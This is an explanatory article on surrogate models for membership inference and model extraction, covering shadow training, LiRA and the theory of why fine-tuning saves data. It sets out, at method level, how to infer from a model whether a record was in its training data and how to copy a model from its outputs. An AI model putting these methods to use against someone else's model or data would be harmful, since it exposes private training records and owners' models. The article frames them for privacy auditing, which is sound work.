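# Building surrogate models by fine-tuning: data needs, similarity to the target and independence from it

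## What is a surrogate model, and what can it be fine-tuned from?

A surrogate model is a machine learning model built to stand in for another model, called the target. People build surrogates when they cannot access the target or do not know something about it, most often which records it was trained on. The idea comes from research on machine learning security and privacy, where surrogates are used mainly for model extraction (training a copy of a model on its answers to queries) and membership inference (deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data).

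Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier that reads a patient's discharge record and predicts which of 100 procedures the patient underwent. An auditor has the classifier and one patient's record, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on that record. The answer can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that anyone who learns that a patient's record helped to train a model of some disease may learn that the patient has the disease. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), lists resistance to attacks as something a developer can document to show that a model is anonymous, and slides from its secretariat, EDPB (2025), name membership inference as one of the attacks to test.

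The auditor runs the record through the classifier, which puts 97% probability on the right procedure. The probability could be high because the classifier trained on this record, or because the case is routine and any competent classifier would get it right. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs to compare the classifier with a similar model whose training records the auditor knows.

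A record that was in the target's training data is a member, and any other record is a non-member. A shadow model is a surrogate whose builder knows its members, and its purpose is to show how a model of this kind scores members and non-members. A reference model has a narrower job, which is to estimate how the target would score a record it had never trained on. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, give the arithmetic. Take a membership score, for example the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, and compute

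calibrated score = score under the target − average score under the reference models.

A routine record scores high under both the target and the surrogate, so the difference is small and the auditor has no reason to suspect membership. A large difference means the target does better on this record than a typical model would.

An extracted model is a surrogate trained on the target's answers to reproduce its behavior. Its builder may want the copy for its own sake, to avoid paying for the original, or as a base for further attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that exact extraction is impossible, so the realistic aim is a different model that performs similarly. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define as how closely the copy matches the target, so a faithful copy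 also repeats the target's mistakes.

These names vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues call the copy a substitute model, many extraction papers call the target the victim, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses "shadow model" and "reference model" as synonyms. Shadow and reference models overlap, since a shadow model that never trained on a given record can serve as a reference model for that record.

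### Starting weights and labels

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce a loss. For a classifier, the usual loss on one record is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Each training step computes how the loss on a small batch of records changes with the weights, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts with weights from earlier training.

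Distillation uses the outputs of one model, the teacher, as labels for training another, the student. The student need not be smaller than the teacher. *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (2019) traces the technique to work on compressing large models into small ones, but its own method uses a teacher and a student of the same size. A builder can combine distillation with fine-tuning by starting from an existing model's weights and training them on the teacher's outputs.

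A surrogate can be fine-tuned from any of four sets of weights, which differ mainly in how much access to the target they require. Access is white-box when the attacker or auditor knows the target's architecture and parameters, and black-box when they can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

Fine-tuning a surrogate from the target's own weights requires white-box access. To reduce computation, Watson and colleagues made a reference model this way, by continuing to train the target on fresh data from the same population. They relied on networks' tendency to forget their original training records as they learn new ones. This took fewer passes over the data than training from scratch, but usually gave a somewhat weaker attack.

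Many targets are fine-tuned from a public pre-trained model, called the base model. A builder who knows which one it is and can download it can fine-tune a surrogate from the same model, even if the target is accessible only through an interface. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the base model as the reference model without any further training, and its test requires one pass through each of the two models per text. The comparison isolates what fine-tuning changed, but it assumes that the base model never trained on the records in question. An auditor may not be able to check this when the pre-training data came from the open web.

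Starting from an unrelated pre-trained model requires no knowledge of the target's history. Any public model suited to the kind of data will do, and it can come from another organisation and have a different architecture. Starting from random weights requires no pre-trained model, but the surrogate then has to learn everything from the builder's data and training. For a shadow model, the builder also has to imitate the target's training recipe. Shokri and colleagues did not know how Google's and Amazon's commercial services trained their models, so they used the same services to train the shadow models.

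The labels can be true ones, such as the procedure a patient actually underwent, or the target's outputs. True labels require no queries to the target, but someone has to have collected them. To use the target's outputs, the builder needs only unlabelled inputs but must query the target once for each. The number of queries the builder may make is the query budget. Membership inference attacks have used both kinds of label. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes one attack built on reference models trained on ordinary population data and another built on models distilled from the target.

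| Starting weights | Access required | Trained on true labels | Trained on the target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own | White-box: a copy of the target's weights | Shadow or reference model closely tied to the target | Little to gain, since the copy already gives these outputs |
| The target's base model | The base model's identity and weights; queries to the target | Shadow or reference model with the target's ancestry | Extracted model with the target's ancestry |
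| An unrelated pre-trained model | Any suitable public weights; queries to the target | Shadow or reference model without that ancestry | Extracted model without that ancestry |
| Random | No weights; queries to the target | Shadow models as Shokri and colleagues built them | Extracted or distilled model trained from scratch |

### Shadow training

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, and they trained theirs on true labels with no weights from the target. The procedure runs as follows.

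1. Gather data in the same format as the target's training data and with a similar distribution. Shokri and colleagues kept it disjoint from the target's own training set, which is the hardest case for the attacker. Where real data was missing they generated synthetic records, either from statistics about the population or by searching for inputs that the target classified with high confidence.
2. Train several shadow models on this data, each on its own sample, in as nearly as possible the way the target's owner trained the target.
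3. Run each shadow model on its own training records and label the outputs "in". Run it on an equal number of other records and label those outputs "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, because a model's outputs look different from class to class.
5. Run the record under test through the target, and give the output and the record's true label to the attack model, which returns a probability of membership.

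The number of shadow models ranged from 10 for a dataset of Texas hospital stays, much like the auditor's, to 100 for small images. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On the hospital data, it exceeded 70%.

All of this depends on step 5, where a rule learned on the shadow models has to work on a different model. Shokri and colleagues explicitly assume that similar models, trained on similar data by the same service, behave similarly. Their results support this assumption for the models they attacked. But some of those models were badly overfitted, meaning that they did far better on their training records than on new ones, which makes the training records rather easy to identify. On the two image datasets, the classifiers got only 60% and 20% of test images right.

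In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reduced the procedure to one shadow model and one attack model, which used only the three highest probabilities in each output. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, this attack reached a precision of 0.95 (the share of records it labelled as members that were members) and a recall of 0.95 (the share of members it identified). When they reran the original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, it reached 0.95 and 0.94.

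Shadow models worked about as well when their architecture differed from the target's. Even a shadow model trained on text from newsgroup posts supported an attack on the CIFAR-100 image classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. But that classifier was badly overfitted, with a test accuracy of about 0.22, and against such a target a crude rule (very confident outputs mean members) will transfer from a shadow model trained on almost any data. The result is therefore weak evidence about targets whose members and non-members look nearly alike, where a good surrogate would matter most.

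### The membership inference game

Comparing attacks requires an exact definition of the task. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The adversary receives the record and its true label, may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must decide whether the record came from the training set. The additional data allows the adversary to train surrogates.

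Ye and colleagues distinguish two versions of the game. One keeps a single trained model and varies the record, which suits an audit of a released model like the hospital's. The other keeps a single record and retrains the model each time, which measures how much the training procedure leaks about that person. Because the two versions measure different things, their success rates are not directly comparable.

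Most attacks give each record a score and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. Early papers mostly reported accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues object that this average can hide severe privacy loss for a few people. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, which destroys the privacy of that 0.1%. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, which makes it useless.

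Real attacks show the same gap. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member if the target's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues found that this attack was 60% accurate overall against a reasonably well-trained image classifier, but among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. The attack was good at identifying non-members but could not reliably identify any members.

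They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds when it misclassifies, for example, only one non-member in a thousand as a member. On CIFAR-10, a similar image set with 10 classes, Shokri and colleagues' attack had 59.6% accuracy but found only 0.3% of members at that false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), had only slightly higher accuracy, 63.8%, but found 8.4% of members.

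The strict threshold matters because members are usually rare. If 10% of 100,000 candidate records are members, LiRA would flag 840 members and 90 non-members at the rates just given, so about nine in ten flagged records would be members. If only 1% are members, it would flag 84 members and 99 non-members, so most flagged records would not be members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, note that an outside attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models, because setting it on the target would require already knowing which records are members. When they set it from shadow models, the false positive rate drifted from its intended value and the share of flagged records that were members often fell substantially. A surrogate that scores records differently from the target can therefore mislead an auditor about the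 error rate as well as about whether a record is a member.

LiRA also shows how much computation good surrogates require. Its builder trains many shadow models on random samples, so that each record is in the training data of half of them. For the record under test, the builder collects the confidence of the models that trained on it and of those that did not, and applies the transformation log(p / (1 − p)) to make the values roughly bell-shaped. The builder then fits a normal distribution to each group and checks which of the two makes the target's confidence more probable. A variant that needs less computation uses only the models that did not train on the record. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets. At six minutes per CIFAR model, training them takes about a day on one machine, but training that many is infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train. Later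 attacks need fewer surrogates, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still names retraining as the main obstacle to routine, large-scale audits.

### The case for fine-tuning the target

Fine-tuning seems an obvious way to reduce the work of training shadow models from scratch. In *A Novel Membership Inference Attack against Dynamic Neural Networks*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2022) did this in the most direct way, by fine-tuning the target itself on substitute data to make shadow models. This required white-box access to the target. Their targets were image classifiers that switch parts of the network on or off for each input. They gave two reasons for preferring fine-tuning to training from scratch.

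One reason to start a shadow model from the target is that the two will stay somewhat similar, so an attack model trained on the shadow's outputs should transfer better to the target's. Shokri and colleagues also assume this kind of similarity, but theirs comes only from a shared training recipe, while here it also comes from shared weights.

The other reason to fine-tune is that it often needs fewer records than training from scratch, so an attacker or auditor can use a smaller substitute dataset or train more shadow models from the same one. *Privacy Auditing of Multi-domain Graph Pre-trained Model under Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) addresses a shortage of data by fine-tuning an "unlearned" model on a limited sample to make a shadow model for network-structured data.

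Li and colleagues assert both reasons in a few sentences. In most settings, their attack beat a baseline whose shadow models were trained from scratch, but it also used internal signals that the baseline lacked, so the comparison cannot show what fine-tuning contributed. Testing the claim about data requires counting the records that fine-tuning saves and finding when it stops saving any. The claim about similarity is harder to test because it requires a measure of how closely two models agree and evidence that closer agreement improves the attack.

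## Why does fine-tuning need less data than training from scratch?

Fine-tuning needs less data because the starting weights already hold some of what the model would otherwise have to learn from new examples. How much less depends on how far the starting weights are from the goal, how precise the result has to be and how much the model still has to learn. Linear regression is simple enough to work this out exactly, and part of the answer carries over to neural networks.

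Papers on transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one task for another, call the first task the source task and the second the target task. Calling the second the "new task" helps avoid confusion with the target model of an attack or audit.

### Regression from a starting point

In linear regression, a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of the features of an example x. Suppose that the true weights are w*, a list of d numbers, and that y also contains random noise with variance s². A builder has n examples and some starting weights w0, and chooses the weights w that minimise

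Σ (y − x·w)² + λ‖w − w0‖².

The sum is the squared error on the examples. The other term penalizes moving away from the starting weights w0, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training from scratch corresponds to w0 = 0. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the penalty as a pull towards the starting weights when the new examples are compatible with them.

We assume the features are orthogonal, meaning that over the n examples, no two features are correlated and each has an average square of 1. This is possible only if n is at least d. The smallest achievable error then follows in four steps.

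1. Without a penalty, the least-squares estimate misses each true weight by a random amount with variance s²/n. Over all d weights, the expected squared error is v = s²d/n.
2. With the penalty, the solution is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate and the start. The start has weight c = λ/(n + λ) in this average, and the estimate has weight 1 − c.
3. Write D² = ‖w* − w0‖² for the squared distance from the start to the true weights. Because the noise averages to zero, the expected squared error of the mixture is (1 − c)²v + c²D².
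4. This is smallest at c = v/(D² + v), which corresponds to λ = s²d/D². The error is then r = D²v/(D² + v).

Solving for the number of examples gives

n = s²d(1/r − 1/D²).

The start appears only in the term s²d/D², which is a fixed number of examples that the builder does not have to collect. Take d = 1,000 and s² = 1, with D² = 1 from scratch and D² = 0.1 from a good start:

| Required error r | Examples from scratch | Examples from the good start | Share saved |
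|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 10,100 | about 1,100 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 19,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 99,000 | 90,000 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 999,000 | 990,000 | 0.9% |

The good start saves 9,000 examples in every row. That is most of what training from scratch needs to reach an error of 0.09, but a very small share of what it needs to reach 0.001. A builder who can tolerate an error of 0.1 needs no new examples, since the start is already that close.

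In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) call the data saved by pre-training the "effective data transferred". In their language models, this saving grew with the amount of fine-tuning data while that data was scarce, but small models with plenty of fine-tuning data did worse with pre-training than without it.

### When a start does harm

Fine-tuning from a bad start can take more data than training from scratch. If D² = 4, the start is further from the goal than zero is, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes 99,750 examples, 750 more than from scratch. The difference is small because the formula assumes the best λ, which is small for a distant start. With that λ, fine-tuning in this case never needs more than 1,000 extra examples, however bad the start.

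But the builder does not know D², and the main risk is trusting a bad start too much. Someone who believes D² is 0.1 would set λ = 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the result is then an equal mixture of the estimate and the start. If D² is really 4, the error is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 4, or about 1.03. Training from scratch on the same examples gives an error of about 0.09, and setting every weight to zero gives 1.

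Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, proves when a trained start beats zero in the same penalised regression. The result is for models with more parameters than examples, independent features of equal variance and a vanishingly small penalty. Let u be the true weights of the source task, σ² the noise in its labels and n₀ the number of source examples. The start helps on average if and only if

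2⟨u, w*⟩ > ‖u‖² + σ²d/(d − n₀ − 1),

where ⟨u, w*⟩ is the inner product, a measure of how far the two sets of weights point the same way. Without source noise, the condition is simply that u lies closer to w* than zero does. Noise makes the condition harder to meet because it pushes the trained start away from u in random directions. The number of new examples does not appear, so under these assumptions a start that helps with 10 examples also helps with 10,000. The same is true of the formula above, where the saving shrinks as a share of the total but never changes sign.

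Hedges also shows that the regularisation that makes a source model best at its own task is almost never the regularisation that makes it the best starting point for fine-tuning. When the source and target tasks are only partly aligned, a good starting point needs stronger regularisation than the source task does. Stronger regularisation also worked better in experiments with neural networks on two image datasets and one dataset of newsgroup posts. A public model's benchmark scores are therefore an imperfect guide to how good a starting point it is for a surrogate.

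Weakening the penalty does not always protect against bad starting weights. When a model has more parameters than training examples, as large networks usually do, the examples leave some directions in weight space undetermined. The model keeps its starting values in those directions, however weak the penalty. For this reason, *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) concludes that poor pre-trained models can make the result worse than a fit that ignores them. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) reports the same harm, known as negative transfer, when the source is not informative enough. It recommends work on diagnostics for deciding when to use a pre-trained model at all.

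### From a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually has no explicit penalty. The builder starts at w0, takes some gradient steps and stops. With orthogonal features, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a penalty. Each step closes the same fraction η of the gap between the current weights and the least-squares estimate, so after t steps the start has weight c = (1 − η)^t in the mixture. If η is 0.01, fine-tuning from the good start on 1,100 examples reaches its best mixture after about 10 steps, while training from scratch on 10,100 examples takes about 240. Further steps would fit the noise and lose what the start contributed.

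*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) proves a related result for less tidy data. It compares the penalised regression with one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which starts from the source weights and updates them one example at a time. In the regime it covers, the error falls at the same rate under both methods, up to logarithmic factors.

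Starting from a source model does more than save a fixed number of examples when the weak features vary much more in the source data than in the new data. Suppose the variance of the k-th feature is proportional to k^−a in the source data and k^−b in the new data, where b exceeds a by more than 1. The source data then contains much more information about the weak features, so fine-tuning re-estimates only the few strongest directions and keeps the source model's estimates for the rest. With a = 2, b = 6 and the other settings from the simulations, the formulas give an error that falls as n^−0.94, where n is the number of new examples and the source data grows as n^0.75. The error falls as n^−0.88 with new data alone and n^−0.75 with source data alone.

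A better exponent eventually outweighs any fixed saving in data. But the result requires the two tasks to have identical true weights and the source data to grow along with the new data. A surrogate builder usually downloads a finished model, so the source data is fixed. The target was also trained for its own task, so the true weights may not be identical.

Shabanzadeh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on educational web text and then fine-tuned it on Python code. With a fixed amount of web text and little Python, fine-tuning gave a lower loss than training on Python alone, but the gap gradually closed as the amount of Python grew, much as in the table above. When the web text grew with the Python data, the fine-tuned model's loss could fall faster at first, but this advantage weakened when the model made several passes over the Python.

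### Judging a start by its predictions

Distance between weights is a poor measure of how similar two neural networks are. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so networks whose weights are far apart can compute the same function. Hypothesis transfer learning instead measures a starting model by how well it already performs the new task.

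In *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, Kuzborskij and Orabona (2014) study a model that adds a linear correction, fitted to n examples from the new task, to the predictions of a starting model, which can be a black box. Their central quantity is R_src, the starting model's expected loss on the new task before further training. They bound the gap between the corrected model's error on its training examples and its error on unseen examples.

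If the starting model is useless, the gap between training error and true error shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. With a good starting model, the gap shrinks as 1/n while n is below roughly 1/R_src, where R_src is the starting model's loss, and halving it takes only twice the data. Leaving constants aside, a loss of 0.01 gives this faster rate for the first hundred or so examples. After that the rate returns to 1/√n, though a small R_src still makes the gap smaller. If R_src is zero, training error and true error are equal, and in Kuzborskij and Orabona's words "no learning is necessary".

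The builder can estimate R_src, unlike D², before training by running the starting model on a small labelled sample. R_src is therefore a natural screening test for a surrogate's starting weights.

The theory assumes independent examples from the new task, bounded inputs and a smooth loss. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to classification losses; "surrogate" in its title refers to loss functions, not to models. The larger restriction is that only the correction is trainable and it is linear in fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a whole network also changes the features.

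### Reusing features and learning new ones

A neural network classifier computes features of its input in its earlier layers and combines them in its last layer, often called the head. In the hospital's classifier, a feature might indicate that a discharge record mentions a joint replacement. Many tasks can use the same features, and learning them is usually the part of training that needs the most data.

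Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse a builder who learns shared features from t earlier tasks with N examples each, freezes them and fits only a new head to n examples. Let C(H) be the complexity of the possible feature maps and C(F) the complexity of the possible heads. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

(1/ν)·√[(C(H) + t·C(F))/(Nt)] + √[C(F)/n],

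where ν measures the diversity of the earlier tasks. Learning the new task alone gives a bound of about √[(C(H) + C(F))/n]. So with plenty of earlier data, the builder's new examples only have to pay for the head.

In the simplest example, logistic regression, the features are k combinations of d inputs. With n training examples, reusing learned features lowers the error bound from about √(d/n) to about √(k/n). If d is 1,000 and k is 10, reaching the same bound takes a hundredth as many examples.

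A closer start, as in the regression table, reduces D² and subtracts a fixed number of examples, whereas good features reduce d and divide the whole requirement. With 10 parameters instead of 1,000, reaching an error of 0.01 from scratch takes 990 examples instead of 99,000. This saving does not shrink in proportion as the builder asks for more precision, provided the features are good enough. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fits a scaling law to language models in which pre-training also multiplies the part of the loss that falls with fine-tuning data.

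The proviso matters because the first term of the bound does not shrink as n grows. If the frozen features are slightly wrong, the error stays above some level however many new examples the builder collects. The theory also assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and that the model can represent the true features. The earlier tasks have to be diverse as well. If none of them depended on a certain feature, the model cannot learn it from their data, and a new task that needs it gains nothing from them. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning the features themselves to future work.

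Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study fine-tuning in a network with d inputs and one hidden layer. The new task depends on m features that the network already has and one that it lacks. They prove that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the missing feature, regardless of m. Learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of md examples.

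The proof assumes an idealised start, in which the inherited features are exactly right and mutually perpendicular, the spare hidden unit has tiny weights, and d is at least of the order of m². It also assumes that training adjusts the head much faster than the hidden layer.

Boursier and Flammarion's experiments show why the speeds matter. They fine-tuned a network with 500 inputs and 20 inherited features, no longer exactly perpendicular, on 4,000 examples, fewer than its 10,500 hidden weights. Updating all layers at the same speed fitted those examples almost perfectly but damaged the inherited features, and the network did poorly on new data. Updating the hidden layer more slowly, or penalising changes to its weights, left the features almost intact and gave much better results. Training only the head could not learn the missing feature. Good inherited features therefore save data only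 if training preserves them, and updating all layers at the same speed, the most obvious procedure, may not preserve them.

In sparse regression, where only a few of many inputs matter, starting from a pretrained model can help even if its coefficients are wrong. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a pretrained model that identifies some of the relevant inputs but not necessarily the size of their effects. Gradient-based training then behaves as if it penalised new inputs but not those identified by the pretrained model, as long as the coefficients of the latter keep their signs.

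Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs matter and the starting model has already identified 90 of them. Without noise, fine-tuning needs on the order of 100 + 10 × log(10,000), or about 190, examples. Training from scratch usually needs on the order of 100 × log(100), or about 460. These figures leave out constants, so only their growth is meaningful. Fine-tuning needs fewer examples because the builder doesn't have to search for the inputs already identified, though the builder still has to estimate all 100 effects.

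This guarantee requires a starting model with no irrelevant inputs and no wrong signs. Declèves and colleagues show that, with noisy data, stopping training at the right time recovers all the relevant inputs and corrects wrong signs, but irrelevant inputs from the starting model may remain. A fine-tuned surrogate can likewise keep mistakes from its starting model that its own training data would never have produced.

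These results take the quality of the starting point as given. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* that a new task needs fewer examples when the pre-trained model is better. They model their framework on methods that fine-tune only a small part of a network.

### How few numbers does fine-tuning have to learn?

If pre-training reduces the effective number of parameters, it should be possible to fine-tune a large model by adjusting only a few numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this. They wrote the weights as

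θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random map from z to a change in all the weights. They then looked for the shortest z that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning, and called its length the intrinsic dimension of the task.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 to recognise duplicate questions, a task with about 363,000 examples. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second.

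To see whether pre-training lowers intrinsic dimension, Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks along the way. It kept falling, although pre-training used none of those tasks' data. Among existing models, larger ones also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

They connect this to data through a bound on the gap between training error and true error. The bound is of the order of √(q/n), where q is the length of z and n is the number of examples. For the paraphrase task, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. With a hundred million parameters instead of 207, the value is above 100, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

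The bound applies only to models trained through the short list z. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, and according to Aghajanyan and colleagues, nobody had yet shown that it stays within such a small space. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of cases right, a model that gets 76.5% right passes. That may be enough for a working classifier, but an extracted model also has to reproduce the target's mistakes, and a membership test depends on small differences in confidence. The result with 207 numbers suggests that simple language tasks need only a small change to a pre-trained model, but it does not establish how small a change would reproduce a particular target.

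### Data to resemble the target and data to differ from it

For an extracted model, the goal in the regression is the target's own weights. A builder who starts from the target itself has a D² of zero and needs no data. The target is also a perfect start in Kuzborskij and Orabona's sense, because it makes no errors when the labels are its own outputs.

A shadow model needs known members, meaning the auditor must know which records it was trained on. An untouched copy of the target resembles it perfectly but can't serve as a shadow model, because its members are the same ones the auditor is trying to find. The auditor still needs fresh records to give the copy members of its own.

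Suppose the hospital fitted its regression model, the target, by least squares to 10,000 records, so that each record has a share of 1/10,000 in the weights. An auditor makes a surrogate by fine-tuning a copy on 1,000 fresh records, and stops when c, the weight of the starting model, is 0.5. Each fresh record now has a share of 0.5/1,000, and each hospital record a share of 0.5/10,000. A fresh record therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital record, but the hospital's records together still account for half of the surrogate.

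More training would remove them, at a price. With d = 1,000 and s² = 1 as before, the target's own squared error is 0.1, and least squares on the fresh records alone has an error of 1. The surrogate's error for a given c is (1 − c)² × 1 + c² × 0.1:

| Weight of the target in the surrogate (c) | Surrogate's squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 |

The most accurate surrogate is 91% target. A surrogate with no trace of the target's members is no more accurate than one trained from scratch by least squares on the same 1,000 records, so starting from the target saves no data in that case. In this model, the saving in data and the trace of the target's members come from the same quantity, c. Neural networks may forget individual records faster than they lose general skill, and Watson and colleagues relied on this when they fine-tuned a target to make a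 reference model. Linear regression cannot represent that difference, but it does give a reason for caution. When parameters outnumber fresh records, some directions keep the target's values however long the training lasts.

Fine-tuning does not reduce every data need. An auditor who wants a threshold that flags one non-member in a thousand needs scores from many non-members, whatever weights the surrogate starts from. Only about 10 in 10,000 non-members would pass such a threshold, and with 1,000 non-members, the threshold would depend on about one record.

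When a surrogate starts from a public model, the fine-tuning data has to teach it how the target differs from that model. If the target was built from the same public model, the only differences are those the owner's fine-tuning added. The differences may be much larger with an unrelated model, and starting from one may even give worse results than training from scratch.

The kind of label also changes the count. A shadow model trained on true labels faces noise, so the formula for n applies directly. An extracted model learns from the target's outputs, which contain no noise if the target returns full probabilities and always gives the same answer to the same input. In a linear model, d independent queries then determine the weights exactly, whatever the start. With fewer queries and random features of equal variance, the queries remove a fraction n/d of the squared distance on average,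 so reaching an error of r takes

n = d(1 − r/D²).

With d = 1,000, reaching an error of 0.09 takes 910 queries from scratch and 100 from the good start. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 990 queries from scratch and 900 from the good start, so the absolute saving also shrinks here, from 810 queries to 90. Large networks have far more parameters than the number of queries anyone could realistically make, so, at least by this count, their builders never make enough queries for the start to stop mattering.

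Starting from a public pretrained model also helps an auditor. If none of the target's training records were in that model's training data, the model carries no trace of them, and the auditor can keep however much of it minimizes error.

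## How large is the saving, and when does it disappear?

When fine-tuning data is scarce, pre-training can substitute for hundreds of times as much data as the builder has. This saving can disappear when data is plentiful, and some small models then perform worse than if they had been trained from scratch. The evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, not from attempts to copy or audit another model.

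### Counting the data that pre-training replaces

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, while others had first been trained on 24 billion characters of text from web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers varied both the size of the network and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000, and ended each run when its loss on unseen code stopped improving.

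For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. Subtracting the Python that the fine-tuned model had used gives the effective data transferred, D_T. While Python was scarce, a simple power law fitted it well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

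Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters saved. If a typical example is a file of 1,000 characters, the builder has 300 files and pre-training replaces another 142,000. The formula is only roughly right here, since Hernandez and colleagues' plot for this very case shows a saving of about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, and the formula gives 475 times. For the same model and more Python, it gives:

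| Fine-tuning data (characters) | Data saved (characters) | Saved per character used |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The absolute saving grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, but much more slowly. Model size has a stronger effect, since increasing the parameter count tenfold multiplies the saving by 2.4, about as much as using 100 times the fine-tuning data. With a fixed amount of Python training data, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving.

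Pre-training on material closer to Python saved more data. When half of the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which raises the saving in the example above from 142 million characters to about 545 million. Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether stray Python in the web text could explain the result. They added a small amount of Python to the text, and the effective data increased far more than it should have if the text had already contained that much. They concluded that most of the saving was real transfer.

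They caution that they studied a single new task, used settings chosen for training on text from scratch, and ended training on the smallest datasets before the learning rate had finished its planned rise.

### The same measurement on heart recordings

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, repeated the measurement on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pre-trained transformers to recognise six diagnoses in 2.3 million ECGs, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks. For all six of these tasks, fine-tuning needed less data than training from scratch.

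The exponents were very different from those for Python. The exponent on fine-tuning data was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 on three tasks whose diagnostic standards were similar to those of the pre-training data, and 0.42 on EchoNext, a dataset for detecting structural heart disease. With an exponent of 1.78, ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies the saving by 60, compared with a factor of 1.5 for text to Python. The exponent on model size was negative on every task, so smaller models saved relatively more.

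On the heart recordings, the closer tasks had the larger exponents. This contradicts the proposal by Hernandez and colleagues that α measures the distance between two kinds of data, with a smaller α meaning that they are closer. An exponent above 1 also implies that each new recording is worth more than the last. That may only mean that the from-scratch model had nearly stopped improving, so that a small difference in loss corresponded to a huge amount of data. The fits come from pairs of points on smoothed curves, and I would not apply either set of exponents to a new kind of data.

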